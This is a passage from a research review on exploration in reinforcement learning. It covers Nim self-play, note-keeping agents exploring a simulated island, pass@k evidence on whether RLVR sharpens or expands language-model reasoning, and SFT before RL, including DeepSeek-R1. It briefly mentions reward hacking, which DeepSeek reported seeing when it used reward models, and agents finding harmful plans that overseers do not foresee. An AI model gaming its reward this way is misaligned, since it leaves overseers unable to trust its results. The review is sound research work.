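| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's favourite moves were also barely better than random ones.

More searching did not reliably help. With five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network gave a 97.4 per cent probability to taking eight. The search tried the winning move about nine times in more than 4 million simulations. In a position with six heaps, where the network gave its wrong move a lower probability, the search found the winning move after about 65,000 simulations.

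Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it can win from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it can find the best move in every position. Self-play can produce a champion that is not an expert, because a champion can steer each game towards positions it plays well. Their five-heap Nim program improved steadily against its own earlier versions but still missed the winning move in some positions.

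They ran two controlled experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the tables chose the right move about 80 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the network had. In the second, they kept the network but gave each player their own heaps, so that the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

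Both results suggest that the program explored the five-heap game well enough but its network had trouble representing the solution. Changing a single counter can turn a winning position into a losing one, and covering one heap removes all information about who is winning. In Go or chess, by contrast, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess.

A result in Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* supports this diagnosis. A network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, but one also given the previous position can learn a rule for undoing the effect of the opponent's last move. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are lost for the player to move. If that player reduces the 3 to 1, the opponent can take the whole heap of 2 and leave another lost position, without counting every column again.

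The experiments don't show that AlphaGo Zero's method can never master Nim. The program used at most 100 simulations per move in training, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero. Zhou and Riis tried only one type of network, and they acknowledge that other designs might do better. Both controls used five heaps, so they can't rule out that poor exploration added to the problem with seven heaps.

Recorded games between human experts would at least have avoided one difficulty of self-play, which labels every position in a game with the eventual winner, even if that player won only because the opponent later made a mistake. But a network that has trouble representing the solution would probably have trouble imitating it as well. A person who knows Nim can explain the method in a few sentences, so general advice might help much more than demonstrations in this game, if the agent could use it.

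### Exploring an island with notes

Go and Nim programs receive a reward for winning, but in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent learns when nobody gives it a reward or a task. At MIT, they put 13 copies of the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, each on its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could walk, jump, and carry and throw objects. The instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

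The island and the agent's conversation were reset every hour for 30 hours, but the agent kept its notes on what had happened and what it believed about the world. The underlying model was not retrained.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each experienced agent and 13 fresh copies an hour to complete each of four tasks. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the highest point on the island, while the fresh copies placed 3.5. Eight experienced agents and two fresh copies built more than two towers of five blocks. Three experienced agents and more than half of the fresh copies failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground. The two groups did about equally well at building one tall tower.

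The notes account for the difference, since the groups were otherwise the same. In one test, the researchers erased every mention of a trick for making extra blocks by throwing the rock hard. The agent then built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. When the researchers removed this false belief, its tallest tower grew significantly.

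Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the island's designers had not known. When Cloos and colleagues deleted this discovery from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

The model was given no demonstrations, but it still had human examples to learn from. It had been trained on a vast amount of human text, which must have contained plenty about jumping, throwing and testing ideas. The study also had no comparison group that spent the 30 hours practising set tasks, so its results don't show whether free exploration was better than directed practice.

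*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, 2026) found a similar benefit from written records in other interactive tasks. Language models explored better when they periodically summarised what had happened, because the summaries preserved important discoveries. Splitting a fixed number of steps between several parallel attempts also helped.

### The argument over learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. He wrote that this helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress eventually levels off and the breakthrough then comes from a more general method that can use far more computation, through search or learning. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

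The essay is mainly about knowledge that researchers put in by hand, so it does not straightforwardly count against language models. Their developers replaced hand-written grammar rules with a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation. But the text these models learn from is a store of human knowledge.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue that AI systems are using up the best human data, and that this data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They think future agents should learn mostly from their own experience, over long periods, with rewards that come from the effects of their actions.

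People could still give feedback in such a system. Silver and Sutton object to judging an action before its consequences are known. If an expert rejects a cake recipe because the ingredients look wrong, the agent can't discover that the cake would have been delicious. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is giving feedback on the result. MONA takes almost the opposite approach, rewarding an agent according to a forecast. Silver and Sutton want agents to find plans that no overseer would foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues worry that some of those plans will be harmful.

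A common reply is that animals don't start from nothing either. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes this point in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A newborn zebra can soon run with the herd, which it can't have learned by trial and error in its first hour, because evolution had already shaped its brain and body. On this view, training on human text does roughly the same for a machine, giving it a useful starting point that would otherwise take an impractical number of trials to reach.

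The comparison is imperfect because evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, whereas a language model learns to predict what people wrote. Text may also leave out things that people do without thinking, such as keeping their balance. But the reply is still a good objection to treating AlphaGo Zero as a model for all learning, because its 4.9 million games harmed no one, and a system could not safely learn surgery through that many attempts on patients.

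Work from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents built on some of the strongest language models available in March 2026 failed at difficult tasks with building blocks. They often put some blocks in the right place but did not learn the key skills. The Princeton researchers suspect that the main obstacle is exploration, both trying things out and coming up with ideas. Later models may do better. The agents on MIT's island did learn new skills through interaction, but they could do so within hours because they started from a model trained on human text.

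Silver and Sutton's main example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, also combines the two approaches. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program checking each one.

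## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

A language model usually answers more questions correctly after reinforcement learning, but this may only mean that it uses a good method more often. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with a reflection argument in 1 of 100 attempts before training and in half of its attempts afterward. Training has raised the probability of a solution the model could already produce, which researchers call *sharpening*. If the argument's initial probability had been 1 in a trillion, nobody could have run enough attempts to see it before training, and it would be fair to call it a discovery.

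Training can produce such a discovery even though it only reinforces answers that the model samples, because the model can learn the parts of a solution from other problems. The proof with ten unusual steps, for example, had a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the model finds the proof about once in 1,000 attempts, without ever having earned a reward for it. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues which found that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

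### Success in many attempts

To tell sharpening from discovery, researchers usually give a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. With a large k, the measure shows whether the model can solve the problem at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

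| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 0.01 | 0 |
| Success rate on problem B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better for someone who asks each question once. Someone who can check answers automatically might prefer the untrained model, since 256 attempts will probably include a solution to problem A. The untrained model is also a better starting point for further training on problem A, because the trained model no longer produces any correct solutions to reinforce.

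Researchers don't know p, so they sample N answers, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k answers picked at random from the N include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. If one of four answers is correct, a random pair includes it half the time, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. When k equals N, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer can raise it from 0 to 1.

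### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Other researchers had trained these with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set of problems. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

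The same thing happened in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck, and on problems with pictures. Yue and colleagues also found that, after training, more problems had a success rate close to 100 per cent and fewer had one of 10 or 20 per cent, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

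They then tested whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's answers. They used *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own answers. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, partly because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. An average can also hide a single decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 1 in a million instead of 1, perplexity rises by only about 1.4 per cent.

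The experiments rule out some simple explanations for the loss. Yue and colleagues tried raising a trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's, and separately tried sampling 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8. Each change helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model. The six algorithms they tested also gave similar results. With all of them, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so RLVR is far from perfect even at sharpening. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions beat the base model at every k.

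Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning, but they leave open whether much more training could. Their curves show a net loss, but an average can fall even when the model learns to solve some new problems. For example, pass@256 falls if training makes ten problems unsolvable and five others solvable.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted gains and losses separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 *epochs* (passes through the whole set), with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

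Chen and colleagues base their explanation on the formula for pass@k, which gives a problem with a success rate of just 2 per cent a pass@256 of over 99 per cent. If even one of eight training attempts succeeds, the success rate is probably above 2 per cent, so more training on the problem can hardly improve its pass@256. The updates still concentrate the model on the answers it already favours, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues call this *overtraining*. By the end of their run, problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts made up 64 per cent of the training, up from 16 per cent.

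They also gave the base model 256 attempts at each of 976 test problems, and it failed to solve 265 of them. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it had lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Some of these changes must be luck, since a problem with a very low success rate might yield one correct answer in the first test and none in the second. More correct answers make luck a less likely explanation:

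| Correct answers out of 256, from the model that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The net loss is real, because chance would produce about as many gains as losses if training had changed nothing. The evidence for gains is weaker. If a problem has five correct answers in total and its success rate hasn't changed, there is about a 3 per cent chance that all five will fall in the later test. Among several hundred problems, a few such flukes would not be surprising. One gained problem had at least ten correct answers, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 such cases. The counts also depend on the details of the test. The paper's main results imply that the base model solved about 766 of the test problems, 55 more than in this count, and that difference is larger than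 the number of gains.

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that RLVR can expand the range of problems a model can solve. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult problems rose above the base model's. GRPO would have produced no update from such problems, but their method lowered the probability of the failed answers, which shifts probability towards answers the model has not tried. The result doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't, because eight failures are common even on problems the base model can solve. If the base model has a 99 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row.

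They built a training method on the same idea. It skips problems that the model solves in at least half of its attempts and gives most weight to those it never solves. The trained model matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on three sets of problems. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30. The model trained with GRPO scored below the base model on all four sets. These results come from one model and one training run per method.

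In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance. After training, models stopped producing any correct answers to more problems than they began to answer correctly. In some models, training made token choices more random on average but final answers less varied. Such a model might phrase its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same answer, so random wording is a poor sign of exploration.

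### Solutions that the model stops starting

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, so it can miss the loss of some ways of solving them. Zhou and Li (2026) studied this loss in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure *coverage*, the share of those solutions that appeared in 320 attempts.

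They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The final model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the untrained model, but far fewer than the model from step 50. Whether RLVR narrowed the search therefore depends on which earlier model the final one is compared with. Much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format, which the untrained model followed in less than 3 per cent of its attempts.

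Only part of the loss comes from harder puzzles that the model could no longer solve. On the 58 puzzles that it could solve at both step 50 and step 275, coverage still fell from 56 to 29 per cent. Another 33 puzzles were solvable at step 50, but the model solved none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts each.

Zhou and Li then looked for where in a solution the narrowing happened. They measured the probability the model assigned to each token of valid, program-written solutions, early and late in training. The average token became about 90 times less probable in the part up to the first operation, such as "4 ×", but only about 1.3 times less probable in the rest of the solution. A separate model trained with GRPO showed the same contrast.

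The model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started. At step 275, it completed a solution with a particular opening in only 1.8 per cent of attempts when it had to choose the opening itself, but in 21.2 per cent when Zhou and Li supplied the opening (the first number and operation). They also supplied 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings at step 275, it completed 53 per cent of attempts, about the same as the 48 per cent at step 50.

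A likely cause is that an opening with slightly below-average results early on becomes rarer, and then has fewer chances to earn reward. Something similar happened with an ordinary math problem, which asks how many biscuits a baker made the year before if he has 110 left after various mishaps. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, the model solved the problem in other ways and never worked backwards in 64 attempts.

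On average across six standard sets of mathematics problems, RLVR raised that model's pass@1 from 38 to 51 per cent but left its pass@64 almost unchanged, at 75 and 76 per cent. Variety in the first calculation fell by 30 per cent. OLMo 3, which was trained on example answers and preferences before RLVR, kept most of its variety, and RLVR raised its pass@64 from 78 to 83 per cent, so narrowing is not inevitable.

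Asking the late Countdown model for a different method barely increased coverage, but mixing the weights of some of its layers with those from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent without reducing pass@1. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and trained several *soft prefixes*, strings of numbers that precede the question and steer the model towards different styles of solution. They rewarded each prefix for leading to correct answers and for producing answers that a classifier could tell apart from those of the other prefixes. This improved pass@4 by up to 11.6 per cent over standard RLVR. Before any training, they had tried ordinary text prefixes, whose benefit shrank as k grew. That shrinking benefit suggests sharpening, because the model could reach many of the same answers without a prefix if it had more attempts.

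### Longer training and separate explorers

*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve if training continues for long enough. *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, found that in current practice losses from this set outweigh gains. Both claims can be true if most training runs are too short or use unsuitable methods.

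Punjwani and Goldblum offer a partial check, because they trained three small models both for 300 steps and for four times as long. Each cell in this table gives pass@1 and then pass@64, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
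| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Separate explorers | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, improved pass@64 in all three models, and longer training improved it further. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they kept training. Repetition is a more likely reason for the difference than the smaller k, since Chen and colleagues trained on the same problems 20 times, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum drew fresh problems for each step. The smaller k can't be the whole explanation, because on one of Chen and colleagues' sets GRPO was already 3 percentage points behind the base model at 64 attempts. The starting models also differed. The two Qwen3 models had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, and Ministral had been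 through preference training.

One way to encourage exploration is to give the model a bonus for unusual answers. In these experiments, adding a novelty bonus to DAPO made the answers more varied but slightly less accurate. It also made the Qwen and Ministral models do worse on general tests, such as tests of knowledge, than they had before training. A reward for mathematics does not measure losses in other subjects.

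Punjwani and Goldblum's own method, Exploration-Distillation, keeps the risky exploration in a separate copy of the model:

1. One or more *explorers* train with a reward for correct answers and an extra reward for correct answers that are unusual.
2. A filter discards wrong, overlong or repetitive answers and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A *student*, which starts from the same model as the explorers, trains to imitate those answers.
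4. The student then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone.
5. The process repeats, with the student as the starting point for the next explorers.

A small network learns to predict the output of another network whose weights are random and fixed. Its error shows how unusual an answer is, because it predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones. The bonus increases with the error.

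With the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the students beat DAPO at every k up to 64. Both the imitation and the later reinforcement learning mattered. For Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out either the filter or the final training reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME to slightly below DAPO's. The student also seemed to use more approaches. A program that groups solutions by method found about 50% more groups in the student's AIME answers than in DAPO's.

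The gains at pass@64 could still be partly sharpening, because the original models might have solved as many problems with more attempts. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose by about 3 percentage points each time k doubled. If that continued, it would match its student's 83.0 per cent at roughly 500 attempts per problem. Qwen3-4B's score rose by only about 1 point per doubling, so it would need well over 10,000 attempts to match its student. These extrapolations are rough, but they suggest that the larger model learned to solve problems it could not easily have solved before.

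### What pass@k can miss

A model sometimes gets the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a pass@256 of 23 per cent and a pass@1,024 of 64 per cent. Lucky guesses should help base models more, because their final answers tend to be more varied.

To check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5 per cent. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of the base models' advantage, but the samples are very small.

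No finite number of failed attempts can show that a solution is impossible. A model that solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises the rate to 1 in 100, the problem will look newly solvable, although the model could already solve it. In the maze with two exits, the agent that finds the better exit once in 100,000 runs has a pass@256 of about 0.3 per cent for that exit, so a test with 256 runs would nearly always count the exit as unreachable.

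The sampling settings also affect which solutions a model can reach. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues restricted the model to the most likely next tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. If the key step in a solution falls in the other 5 per cent, the model will never take it, however many attempts it gets. A small increase in that step's probability can then allow the model to produce a solution that had seemed impossible.

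Pass@k also doesn't measure which method a model uses. The model that stopped working backwards from 110 biscuits lost a strategy, but its pass@64 on that problem stayed perfect. A model could also find a new proof of something it could already prove without changing its pass@k. To detect a new strategy, researchers have to compare the solutions themselves and estimate how probable the important steps were before training.

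### Solutions to open problems

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested AI models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such tests avoid some weaknesses of standard problem sets. If a problem is really unsolved, a model can't have memorised its solution, and a correct proof would be new to people as well as the model. Someone still has to check that the proof is valid and that nobody had already published it.

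Success on an open problem would not show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The system's training text, any worked solutions it imitated, the tools it could use and the amount of computation spent on each problem could also have contributed. A model trained only to predict text might already have been able to find the proof once in 10,000 attempts by combining ideas from different papers. In that case, reinforcement learning would have made the model more likely to produce a proof it could already find, even though no mathematician had thought of it.

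To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the same open problems to the same model before and after that training, with the same tools and number of attempts. They would also need to measure how likely the earlier version was to produce the successful proof. Developers of the most capable models rarely release that version, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from small open models.

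## Training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning

How developers prepare a language model partly determines what it can find during reinforcement learning. They usually prepare it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, which are problems with the reasoning written out up to the answer. People write some of these solutions, but stronger language models now write many of them.

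### What worked solutions give and what they fix

Worked solutions teach a model the format that the reward requires. A checking program has to find the model's final answer before comparing it with the correct one, so a correct answer in the wrong place gets no reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) began their main experiments with Llama models that Meta had already fine-tuned, because the untuned versions didn't reliably follow the required format.

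Worked solutions also teach vocabulary and methods, which can give the model its first successes. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples attempts in groups of 16, about 0.16 per cent of the groups will contain a correct answer to reinforce. If SFT raises the success rate to 5 per cent, about 56 per cent of the groups will. Rahman and colleagues had to use larger models on one set of graph puzzles because the smaller ones never succeeded in 16 attempts.

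The drawback is that SFT trains the model only on the route in the example. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with algebra in 3 per cent of attempts and with a diagram in another 3 per cent, and the only worked solution uses algebra. Fine-tuning might raise the algebra rate to 40 per cent and cut the diagram rate to 0.01 per cent. The model now solves the problem far more often, but only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a solution with a diagram. If diagrams would have worked better on harder problems, the model has little chance of learning that.

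*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to reduce this dependence on a single solution path. One method trains the model on several solutions to each question, from an expert, a stronger model and the model itself. A model trained by imitation usually can't do better than its examples. This limit doesn't strictly apply when reinforcement learning follows, because the reward can favour better answers, but the model still has to produce them.

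### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped training on worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They did this because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They also argue that human-written solutions often leave out useful steps, such as reconsidering an approach or checking a result.

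The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received equally weighted rewards for reaching a correct result, which a program checked, and for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Guo and colleagues did not use a reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking when such models were used in large-scale training.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The total, about 5.3 million answers, is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. The KL penalty was light, with a weight of 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point in stages.

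On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the share to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. Performance jumped again late in training, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

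R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. A correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages, so training did not discourage mixing them. R1-Zero was also weaker at tasks its training had not covered, such as writing.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to fix these problems. It started from the same base model and went through four stages:

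1. **Worked solutions.** The base model trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The reward was for correct answers, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. **More examples.** The researchers sampled new answers, kept the good ones, added examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned again.
4. **More reinforcement learning.** Programs checked the reasoning tasks, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

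Most of the worked solutions in the first stage came from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results. The examples therefore contained reasoning produced by reinforcement learning, written in a style that people preferred. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to make a better product, and warn that users may trust reasoning written in the first person more than they should.

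They tested the model after each stage. The scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
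| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. Its lead on the AIME was only 1.9 percentage points, or about half a problem out of 30, and it did worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions.

The results show that a strong base model can learn to solve difficult problems without SFT on worked solutions. They also show that imitation can be efficient, since training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. However, DeepSeek had those examples only because of R1-Zero's earlier exploration.

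The results don't show that a model can learn to reason without human examples, because DeepSeek-V3-Base had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. They think this training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning then picked out and improved the good ones, which is close to sharpening.

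The two models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of starting with SFT. The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after stage 2, which scored 77.9 and 74.0 per cent on the AIME. But either of two other differences might explain the gap. R1 had the extra reward for consistent language, which slightly reduced performance in a separate test, and its maximum answer length in stage 2 was half of R1-Zero's at the end of training.

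### When copying gets in the way

*SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison using models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers first built a set of worked solutions. A language model wrote a detailed caption for each picture, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about the question from the caption, and another model tidied the wording. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers.

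They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO, with and without SFT on 25,000 of these solutions beforehand. The scores are averages over six tests of mathematics and logic with pictures:

| Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, already tuned to follow instructions | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base version | 30.7 | 25.7 |

In a smaller model, fine-tuning on even 5,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning with GRPO led to clearly worse final results. The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with a higher reward but improved less. The model trained on 10,000 solutions rose from about 0.20 to only about 0.35, while the model trained on none rose from about 0.05 to about 0.5.

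Chen, Tu and colleagues blame what they call *pseudo reasoning paths*. The fine-tuned models imitated the style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including its hesitations and second thoughts, without necessarily learning when to reconsider, and the extra steps were often uninformative or wrong.

However, this experiment tests the effect of poor preparation as much as the effect of training order. In the smaller model, SFT on 25,000 examples cut the average score from 31.8 to 21.6 before any reinforcement learning, and SFT on 126,000 cut it to 12.7. The examples may have suited the task poorly, because DeepSeek-R1 had worked from captions while the learner had to work from the picture, a difference that resembles the imitation gap. The reinforcement learning was also short. The models trained with GRPO alone went through only 49 steps, so a model that had learned bad habits from SFT would have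 had little time to unlearn them.

### A high score can be a bad start

SFT can also raise a model's test scores while making it worse at learning from the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, then trained them with GRPO. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after GRPO.

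Repetition was one cause of the mismatch. When a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on the same examples eight times instead of twice, it scored higher after SFT but lower after reinforcement learning. Short examples also raised the score quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but the model then gained less from reinforcement learning than one trained on a random mix of lengths.

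Suppose, as an extreme case, that one model always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 40 per cent of its attempts. The first model has the higher score, 50 per cent against 40. But all its attempts at any one problem earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. Almost every group of attempts by the second model at the same problem contains both right and wrong answers, so that model can keep improving.

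Pass@64 differs between these two models because the first still solves half of the problems in 64 attempts, while the second solves practically all of them. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT predicted which models would do best after reinforcement learning better than the ordinary score did. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. When they varied which worked solutions the Llama model learned from, the correlation was 0.94 for pass@64 and 0.69 for the ordinary score. For the Mistral model, the figures were 0.98 and 0.70.

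In experiments that varied the amount of repetition, the loss on worked solutions held back from training was about as good a guide. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its examples, even while the test score is still improving. Either check needs much less computing time than a full reinforcement learning run, which took up to five days in this study.

Some models gained nothing from training on worked solutions first. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more worked solutions substantially raised the score after SFT, but the score after reinforcement learning stayed about the same. Repeating the examples lowered the final score. Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm, and they reported the best result from several runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

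### When a model needs the examples

Rahman and colleagues found a case in which reinforcement learning succeeded only after SFT. They studied reinforcement learning with weak supervision, where the model has very few training problems, many answers in the key are wrong, or there is no answer key and the reward comes from the model's own outputs.

In one experiment, the models trained on just eight mathematics problems. The table gives the number of steps before the training reward stopped rising, and the gain by then on MATH-500, a standard test:

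| Model | Steps | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

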